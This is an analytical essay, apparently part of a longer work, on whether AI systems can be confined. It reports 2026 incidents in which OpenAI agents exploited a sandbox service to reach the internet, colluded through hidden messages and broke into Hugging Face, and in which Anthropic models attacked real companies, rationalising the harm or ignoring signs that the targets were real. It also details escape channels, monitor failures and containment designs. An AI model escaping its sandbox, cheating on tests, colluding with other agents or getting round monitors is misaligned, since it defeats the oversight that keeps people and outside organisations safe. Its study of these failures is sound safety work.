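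How much a clean inspection proves depends on the inspectors. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that the box has an open route, and let d be the chance that the inspectors would find such a route if it existed. If they find nothing, the chance that a route exists is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If there is a 50% chance that the box has an escape route its designers missed, a clean report from inspectors who catch 90% of such routes lowers that chance to about 9%. A clean report from inspectors who catch only 20% lowers it to 44%. Keepers can estimate this detection rate by having someone plant flaws in the box and counting how many the inspectors find. But the estimate may be too high for flaws that no person would think of, because a person thought of the planted ones.

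Critics can also make the argument impossible to refute. They can count any escape as proof that they were right, and if an AI stays in for ten years, they can say that it was biding its time or that a cleverer one would have got out. The same reasoning would show that every bank vault is inadequate. To be useful to the keepers of a particular box, a critic has to state in advance roughly how capable an AI would need to be to get out and how long it would take.

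A complete list of escape routes would count against the argument, and MIRI's review claims to offer one for physical channels. A thorough search that found no unforeseen routes would also count against it. Suppose keepers reward a capable AI for every route it reports, and after months of work it has found all the flaws they planted and no others. Step 3 would then look doubtful for that box and for AI systems of about that strength. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the AI could report the planted flaws and hide a real one for its own use.

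### Two circuits that used more than their wiring

Two experiments by researchers at the University of Sussex are the usual examples of a search finding physical effects that its designers hadn't planned for. Both used evolutionary search, in which a computer generates random designs, tests and scores each one, keeps the better ones, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. The program has no built-in knowledge of electronics and selects designs only by their scores.

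*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an evolutionary search for a circuit that could tell a 1,000 hertz tone from a 10,000 hertz tone, giving a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other. Thompson used a chip whose connections software can rearrange. He allowed the search 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to measure time. Within about 5,000 rounds of 50 designs each, the search produced a circuit that did the job almost perfectly.

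Some of the cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They must have influenced the rest through some physical property of the chip that the wiring diagram didn't show, so an engineer relying on the diagram would have removed them as useless. The same design worked less well on a different part of the same chip.

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, tried to evolve an oscillator on a board of transistors joined by programmable switches. An oscillator is a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal by itself. Some of the evolved circuits scored well without generating a signal, because they picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

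The board had no radio among its parts, so an inspector who looked for one would have found nothing. This weakens one advantage of physical limits, which is that somebody can open the case and check them. The example robot loses only a little of that advantage, because both searches could rewire their hardware thousands of times, while a language model can affect what the circuits of its chip do but can't rearrange them.

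Neither experiment was an escape, because nobody had confined the circuits and the circuits were not trying to get out. In Bird and Layzell's case, information entered the circuit rather than leaving it. Each search also received a score after every attempt, and Thompson's made about 250,000 attempts. An AI trying to signal to someone outside would often not learn whether the signal had arrived.

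The experiments support step 2, since both pieces of hardware had properties that their designers' plans omitted. They also suggest that a searcher can make up for a lack of intelligence with a very large number of attempts. Bird and Layzell's scoring rule rewarded an oscillating output wherever it came from, so the search found a way to use an outside oscillation instead of generating its own. In 2026, some AI agents similarly looked outside their sandboxes for the answers to a test.

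### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents belonged to OpenAI, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have no solution.

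The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents could install software through a service that OpenAI ran internally. That service had internet access so that it could download the software. The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in the service. The decisive flaw was previously unknown, according to the statement that OpenAI (2026) first published on 21 July. The agents also used the service to leave one another messages, although they were meant to work separately.

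The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent whose training task needs files from the internet tries to reach them through the service, and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; at about this time, an internal team sees an agent using the messages, and forbidden internet access |
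| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through another flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
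| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and to link its own agents to the break-in |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the early July response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their importance. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had already identified the messages, but that knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it.

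The incident supports the argument from unforeseen routes because the main way out was a software service that OpenAI had set up partly as a precaution, so that sandboxes would not have to contact outside suppliers directly. The repair in early July also fits the argument. OpenAI blocked the routes it had discovered, but the agents found another within a day of the tests resuming.

Foreseeing other parts of the incident required no exceptional insight. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University with no stake in either company, criticises OpenAI in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* for doing nothing after the sighting in May and for rebuilding the service in July without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July the agents were using a publicly known flaw to gain more control over OpenAI's own computers.

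Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents during the attack and found that most of them failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). As in Thompson's experiment, the number of attempts seems to have mattered at least as much as the quality of any one of them. Designers who ask whether they could break out of their own box in an afternoon are therefore imagining a much weaker searcher than the AI they will face.

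### Getting out without wanting to be free

OpenAI's investigation found that its agents were mainly trying to pass the test, and went to Hugging Face because they guessed the solutions might be there. During the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Writers on confinement, by contrast, usually imagine an AI that wants its freedom.

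Most of the agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found the answer. It didn't, so the attacks did not improve their scores.

As the agents worked together, some stopped pursuing their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. One agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Separate sandboxes would normally have kept one agent's bad judgement from affecting the others, but the messages between agents removed that protection.

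A question the example robot can't answer from inside the box gives it a reason to look outside, even if its keepers feel safe because it has shown no wish to leave. The agent of 8 May was only trying to complete a spreadsheet. Keepers can weaken this incentive by treating "I can't find out from here" as a good answer, provided they also trained the model to treat it as one.

OpenAI adds that the models ran without the protections it gives customers. In a later test, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this kind of task, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. That makes an ordinary chatbot much less likely to do the same. The result is less reassuring about confinement, because people confine an AI when they don't trust such instructions to control it.

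### An alert that didn't stop the run

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July, and on 18 August it announced stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that another agent got out on 20 September. OpenAI had given the agent an offline copy of the web for a task that involved searching for information, but the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

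This did far less damage than the July attack. The research group Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when the article appeared.

Monitoring worked much faster than it had in the summer. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system flagged the agent within 15 minutes and that a person began examining the case three minutes later. But the automatic system that should then have stopped the run failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI later found that its monitors had missed other attempts to use the same gap.

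Two and a half hours is much shorter than eight weeks, and would be short enough to interrupt the theft of a large model over a slow channel. But an AI could still send a message of about 22,500 characters in that time at 20 bits a second, the rate at which sound carried data between two laptops. An internet connection is vastly faster.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to gain access. The two assumptions were supposed to back each other up, but both proved wrong in the same week.

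OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to IANS, the pause was to last until the company had confirmed the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing.

Before returning to normal work, OpenAI rebuilt its sandboxes and had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new paths to the internet, among other things. This supports the critics' argument, because the designers had just dealt with two failures and had every reason to look hard, yet they still missed routes that their models found. The test also let OpenAI discover those routes itself rather than hear about them from another company's security team.

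### Internet access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those six runs made up three incidents and involved three organisations.

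The earliest incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. The number of incidents known before July was therefore small partly because nobody had looked very hard for them.

In each test, Anthropic asked the model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and told it that the setting was a simulation with no internet access. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models therefore did not have to break out to reach the internet, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape.

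They responded very differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
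- A newer research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three cases that differed in many other ways.

These incidents give little support to the argument from unforeseen routes. The route was an ordinary internet connection, which any designer would list first and which Anthropic and Irregular both believed was closed. They would have found the problem by trying the connection before the tests began, not by imagining more routes. Designers can fail by not checking that a familiar route is closed, although critics sometimes write as though the main danger lay in exotic ones.

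In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's own aims and judgement). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, attributes them to both, and identifies two alignment problems: a tendency to reason toward convenient conclusions and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later view fits the evidence better, since a misconfigured network can't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real. The same assessment covers a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, but the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was misbehaviour rather than an escape.

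Anthropic also acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When it reviewed recent tests inside its own sandboxes, it found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox itself to reach something outside. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a software sandbox can contain a model. However, automated monitors did this review, and OpenAI's monitors missed some attempts in September.

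### Networked sandboxes and a sealed robot

All these failures happened while companies were training or testing models, which supports the 2016 warning by Babcock and colleagues that safety tests may be unsafe. The causes were ordinary: flaws in common software, a connection somebody had left open, an automatic stop that didn't work, and people who were slow to act on what they saw. No agent is known to have escaped by using heat or ultrasound.

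The sandboxes were software partitions on computers that belonged to large networks, and none was physically sealed. The failures in July show how hard it is to isolate part of a network with software, which is a narrower problem than confinement in general. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) goes too far in concluding that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, because the environments that failed included a service with its own internet connection.

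A real air gap would have stopped the agents from reaching the internet in all of these cases, because there would have been no download service to exploit and no connection for staff to misconfigure. The incidents therefore support the proposal to seal an AI in a robot insofar as the robot has no network connection. They don't support the proposal's other two measures, a weak body and a rule that the AI may only speak, because neither would have made a difference to agents that worked by sending data.

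Heat and sound may be dangerous channels even though nobody has seen an agent use them to escape. An agent on a network has no reason to try a channel that carries a few bits an hour when it may be able to reach a faster one. In an OpenAI red-team exercise, agents that had been isolated from one another built a link through hardware they shared, so AI systems can find physical channels when they have a reason to look. How often they would do so from inside a sealed box is unknown, since no company has published such a test.

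In July 2026 the agents left through the one service OpenAI had permitted them to use, and OpenAI later removed that service from its research sandboxes. A similar failure could still happen with the example robot, whose permitted outlet is speech. Its keepers can't remove speech, because the robot is meant to talk.

The keepers could also repeat Anthropic's mistake by wrongly believing that someone had removed the robot's wireless module. A quick search with a radio detector would catch most such mistakes.

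Stopping the AI also depends on people, since even a remote stop button works only if somebody decides to press it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and a largely correct explanation of it, but they let the test continue. Each odd event probably looked like a minor nuisance in a busy research system. A robot's keepers have an easier task because they watch one machine instead of thousands of agents. But if the robot has worked well for a year, they may be just as ready to dismiss a strange noise or an unexpected signal.

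### Whether a model uses an opening

Designers will sometimes leave an opening by mistake, so it also matters whether a model that finds one will use it. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August suggests this depends partly on training. Researchers deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. They then gave it simulated security tests, in which another language model made up the results of its actions, so it could not reach any real system.

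After training in which it cheated a lot, the model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of outside companies. The same model before this training and several publicly available Claude models misbehaved less. Anthropic concludes that a lot of cheating in training can lead a model to take a long series of harmful steps to finish a task.

The experiment measured what a model is inclined to do in a sandbox, not how strong Anthropic's real sandboxes are or how good the model is at finding a way out. A new model could be less likely than its predecessor to use an opening but better at finding one.

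A model that leaves an opening alone because it suspects a test might use the same opening when it believes nobody is testing it. Mythos 5, by contrast, mistook the real internet for a simulation and attacked it. Keepers therefore can't make a model safe simply by convincing it that it is being watched or that nothing around it is real.

Better training would still help a great deal. If, for example, it cut the share of openings that a model uses from 40% to 4%, a designer's oversight would lead to trouble a tenth as often. But that improvement would come entirely from changing the model, and confinement was supposed to make trusting the model unnecessary.

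## Designs that combine several barriers

Designers who expect to miss an opening can put another barrier behind it. Security engineers call this defence in depth. If a box has three barriers, each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Independence also makes testing cheaper. To show with 95% confidence that one barrier fails less than one time in ten, a tester needs 29 attacks in a row that don't get through, which makes 87 for all three. Testing the whole box against a target of one in a thousand would take about 3,000.

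Real barriers often depend on the same supplier, password or technician. Suppose that each of three barriers fails one time in ten overall, and that one time in a hundred a single cause defeats all three. The chance that all three fail is then about 1.1%, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if they failed independently. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help, and testing the barriers one at a time could easily miss the shared cause. In July 2026, for example, a single internal service at OpenAI defeated two kinds of isolation by letting agents both reach the internet and exchange messages.

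The multiplication also works only for barriers on the same route. Suppose the AI has to pass three barriers to reach the internet, but to act through speech it has to get past only one, a gatekeeper's judgement, which also fails one time in ten. The chance that at least one route is open is

1 − (0.999 × 0.9) ≈ 10%

Extra locks on the example robot's computer would therefore reduce the overall risk very little. A second barrier on speech, such as a delay before anyone may act on what the robot says, would help more.

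### What a container has to do

The 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues lists six things that a container for a human-level AI should do:

- Prevent inputs and outputs that the developers didn't intend.
- Protect logs, so that developers see what the AI actually did and not what it wants them to see.
- Support reliable checks, including "tripwires" that shut the AI down if it does something forbidden. The AI should be unable to remove these or study them closely.
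- Make runs reproducible, so that developers can repeat odd behaviour and examine it.
- Allow a secure reset that returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- Keep simultaneous tests from exchanging information.

An air gap helps mainly with unintended inputs and outputs. If the example robot can edit the record of its own conversations, its keepers can't trust that record, however well they seal the case. Making the robot's behavior reproducible also takes extra work, because a microphone never picks up exactly the same sound twice. The keepers would have to record everything the robot hears and play it back.

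No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues thought developers could build a container that did, mostly from existing parts. They proposed arranging the parts in layers, so that the AI could attack an outer layer only after breaking the one inside it. Alarms in the outer layers would give people a chance to shut the AI down before it got any further.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) reported that critical flaws had been found within the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they had looked at. They therefore recommended combining different kinds of barriers. Two copies of the same product would share the same flaws, so an AI that got through one could get through the other.

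The 2016 paper also sorts containment measures by what they cost the developers:

- Light measures are about as much trouble as adopting a new software library. An off switch within easy reach costs even less.
- Medium measures make the AI noticeably slower or harder to develop.
- Heavy measures severely limit its performance or usefulness, as when it may answer only a few multiple-choice questions.

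A measure's class can depend on the setting. MIRI estimates that shielding a data centre might add less than 1% to the price of its hardware, but a metal box that muffled the example robot would defeat the robot's purpose. Banning phones from the room is a light measure in a laboratory but a fairly heavy one in a home.

Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were enough for the research being done in 2016, but unlikely to be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself. They also thought that, beyond some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI shouldn't have two-way conversations. That would rule out the example robot, because all it does is converse.

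Strict measures can also weaken confinement. The 2017 guidelines warn that researchers may break something essential to work around a container that gets in their way. A moderate measure that researchers tolerate may work better than a strict one that they quietly bypass.

### Tests that need a container first

The developers still have to choose how strong the container should be before they know what is going into it. Babcock and colleagues give the example of an AI being tested on an old video game, with its only instruction being to get the highest score. A capable AI would exploit the game's bugs, as expert human players already do. If those bugs led to flaws in the computer running the game, the AI might exploit them too, because doing so would keep raising its score. It could do this without wanting freedom, or even knowing at the start that anything existed outside the game.

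Developers test a confined AI to find out how capable it is, but they would need to know that already to tell whether the test is safe. Babcock and colleagues write that tests that could reveal whether testing is safe are "not necessarily safe themselves", and they want a container to hold even if the AI turns out to be much more intelligent than expected. Developers can also start with weaker systems and increase their ability in small steps, but this works only if ability doesn't jump between steps.

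### Limiting how often people use the AI

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) borrows a layered design from nuclear power plants. The table lists the four levels of defence and their rough equivalents in a reactor.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | A reactor whose physics limits the chain reaction | Goals and structure that make failures mild |
| Early shutdown | Rods that drop in when the reaction speeds up | Monitors that stop the AI when it turns against its keepers |
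| Containment | A concrete building | Isolation from the outside world |
| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways of stopping an AI that has escaped |

If each of the four levels independently fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Turchin expects most from early shutdown and much less from the box, which might have a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI. Early shutdown is meant to catch a "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI that seemed cooperative begins to work against its keepers. An AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision might be visible for a short time, perhaps only a millisecond. People or monitors would have to be able to read the AI's thoughts to catch it, and Turchin acknowledges that most neural networks are opaque.

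The most distinctive part of the model is a limit on use. Turchin calls each use of the AI a "tick" and supposes that each tick has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through 1,000 ticks safely is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

At the same risk per tick, a robot that has ten conversations a day would have about a 69% chance of getting through a year. Unlike any lock, limiting use reduces the risk from every route at once, including speech and routes nobody has thought of, but it also means people get fewer answers.

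Turchin suggests getting as much use as possible from each tick. For example, people could ask a powerful AI once for a simpler program that searches for drugs, and then use that program as often as they like. But a long program gives the AI far more influence than a short answer does, so the tick that produces it is probably riskier than most, and somebody has to check the program before running it.

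### Why the nuclear comparison only goes so far

These probabilities are illustrative. Turchin also lists about 30 confinement measures and supposes that each fails 90% of the time. If the measures fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If they overlap so much that they are worth only ten independent measures, that chance rises to about 35%.

Turchin notes that Yudkowsky objects to this kind of multiplication because a capable enough agent may get through every stage, which would make the AI's own ability a shared cause of failure. Reactors don't have this problem, since a chain reaction can't work out how to defeat the control rods. Nuclear contamination also weakens as it spreads, whereas an escaped AI could gain computers and money. Turchin accepts much of this. The design is meant to stop an AI from becoming superintelligent, not to hold one that already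 is.

Engineers also have decades of records from similar reactors, while each new AI model may behave in ways that its predecessor didn't. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any of its most advanced training runs. But it treats full safety cases as a goal, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

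The nuclear safety record supports using several layers of defence. Turchin points out that Chernobyl lacked some of the usual defences and that its operators had turned others off. The accident also happened during a safety test, which fits the warning from Babcock and colleagues.

### Separating the AI from its guard

Turchin limits how often people use the AI, while *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) redesigns the computer it runs on. Data centres already use a hypervisor, a program that controls what other software on the same machine may do. The hypervisor normally shares processors with that software, so information can leak between them. Guillotine gives the hypervisor its own processor cores and memory, and no wires connect the AI's cores to that memory.

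The guard can still pause the AI's cores, read their memory and cut their power, and the AI can use a network or storage device only through the guard. The separation removes many side channels between the AI and its guard without anyone having to list them. This partly addresses Lampson's worry that such lists may be incomplete, but only for channels inside the computer. The machine's heat and the answers people receive could still carry information out.

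Guillotine has six levels of isolation, which would carry over to the example robot fairly easily.

| Level | In Guillotine | For the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The AI uses its permitted inputs and outputs | It answers questions aloud |
| Probation | Administrators restrict these or record more | It may discuss only approved subjects |
| Severed | The AI loses all inputs and outputs but keeps its power | Keepers disconnect the microphone and loudspeaker and examine the computer |
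| Offline | The machine loses power, and switches disconnect its cables | Keepers take out the battery |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them | Keepers cut the wiring |
| Immolation | The system destroys the hardware | Keepers destroy the robot |

The remote stop button in the original proposal stops only the motors, so it doesn't reach any of the stricter levels. Disconnecting the robot would be more useful, because it would silence the AI at once while preserving the evidence of what it had been doing.

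Seven administrators control the level of confinement. Five must agree to relax it, but any three can tighten it. An AI would therefore have to win over five of them, either to be released or to stop the rest from tightening its confinement. If each administrator has an independent 10% chance of giving in, the chance that at least five do is about 1 in 5,700. However, administrators who hear the same argument may give in together, which would raise that chance.

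The guard and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if the signals stop. By contrast, the run on OpenAI's system in September continued when the automatic stop failed.

The hardest part of the design is deciding when to move to a stricter level. Mickens and colleagues leave this to a "misbehavior detector" and sketch several possible methods for building one. Without a good detector, Guillotine could confine the AI well but stay at its standard level while the AI gives subtly harmful advice. Mickens and colleagues also describe no prototype, and they don't measure Guillotine's security or how much it would slow an AI down.

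### What OpenAI was running in late 2026

Turchin's system is also only a proposal, and it deliberately leaves out the cost of each measure. Several of its parts do exist, including sandboxes, virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) and devices that require several people's approval. OpenAI has combined some of them. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let its most advanced models reach the internet during training.

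OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a defence in depth that combines training models to behave well, sandboxing them, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives more detail. During research, OpenAI puts a sandbox around the model, a virtual machine around the sandbox, and a network boundary around the group of computers. Monitors watch everything its most advanced models produce, and a job should stop automatically if one of these models reaches the internet.

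A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Output also stops if the control system breaks down, much as Guillotine goes offline when its signals stop.

The 35 seconds start when staff order a halt, which may be some time after the misbehaviour begins. If staff had ordered a halt as soon as they began examining the case of 20 September, the new system could have ended that run in under 19 minutes instead of two and a half hours. In 35 seconds, the example robot could speak 70 to 100 words, or send about 87 characters at the rate achieved when two laptops exchanged data by sound.

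OpenAI relies on containment mainly during research, because it doesn't think a model's training alone can yet prevent harm. Once a model passes a safety review, employees use it outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and from then on relies more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. Its containment is therefore temporary, as Babcock and colleagues intended, whereas the example robot is confined to its body permanently.

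### Proofs about the software

Every software barrier may contain mistakes, and a mathematical proof can rule some of them out. Mickens and colleagues wanted developers to prove their hypervisor correct, as others had done for the small operating system seL4, but warned that such work is notoriously laborious. AI has since made it much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

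EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. Each has roughly this form:

For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program, running on the modelled computer, finishes without a crash or a memory error.

A 64-megabyte file contains about 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Nobody could test them all, but a proof covers every one. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so keepers could safely accept it from a confined AI, provided that people read the statement being proved and make sure it matches what they need.

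But the theorem is about a model of a computer, which consists of instructions, memory and rules for how the instructions change the memory. The model leaves out heat and sound, so a program can satisfy the theorem while the chip running it warms the air. Engineers could add some physical effects to the model, but they would then have to measure whether the real machine matches it, and measurement cannot prove that it does. A real chip may also have a manufacturing fault that the model lacks.

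The model used in the proof also leaves out people. Proving that a program won't crash doesn't rule out that it will print a persuasive lie. To prove that the example robot's speech is safe, somebody would have to specify mathematically which sentences would lead which listeners to do harm, and nobody knows how to do that. A proof also can't stop an employee from plugging in the wrong cable.

Even within software, these proofs cover libraries, not containers, and a program that never crashes may still leak a secret. They help containment by making it realistic to prove stronger properties of a small, simple container. Such a proof would have helped in July 2026, when agents left OpenAI's sandboxes through software flaws, but not in the Anthropic incidents, where people had left the internet connection open.

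### What experts conclude

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped popularise the subject, recommends containment only as a supplement to giving an AI good goals. He also suggests building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if they all agree. This form of defence in depth has the usual weakness that oracles that learned from the same data may make the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building an oracle with no internet access and restricted answers if superintelligence were known to be only ten years away.

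Yampolskiy sees containment as a way to gain time. He doubts that anyone could confine a superintelligence permanently, but the 2017 guidelines he wrote with Babcock and Kramar describe containment as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers work on making them safe without it. A year of containment is very useful if it reveals a dangerous flaw that developers can repair, but does little good if a competitor releases an unconfined AI in the meantime.

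Some people think containment is easier than its critics suppose. They argue that developers can remove the clock, the network and every source of randomness from the AI's computer, so that the AI learns only what they choose to give it. Any hardware errors would be random, so they would teach it nothing. Making a program fully repeatable in this way need not slow it down much, and Babcock and colleagues already require containers to do this.

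Critics reply that the method works only if the training data reveal nothing about people or their world, and that even the choice and format of abstract problems reveal some of this. Such an AI would also be of little use outside subjects like mathematics. The argument also concerns information reaching the AI, whereas the main worry about a talking robot is information getting out. The optimists' case is still a good one for a mathematical AI whose answers a computer can check.

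Yudkowsky and Soares consider confinement unworkable for a superhuman AI, because anyone who follows advice they can't check acts for the AI, as Alice does in their imagined example. Others doubt that people would use strong containment even if it worked. Turchin estimates that a complete system would take years of work by hundreds or even thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and thinks competition between developers makes such an effort unlikely. A container that seems safe might also encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments.

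OpenAI's practice gives both sides some support. It shows that a company under intense competition will add several layers of containment, and even pause training, after a serious failure. But OpenAI lets its models out of the sandbox once it wants employees to use them, which is when the example robot's keepers would rely on containment most.

These experts disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different systems in mind. Someone could consistently believe both that a good container could hold a human-level AI during a month of tests and that no container would make a superintelligence safe to consult for years. No published survey appears to cover how well AI researchers expect either kind of confinement to work, so nobody can say which view is the most common.
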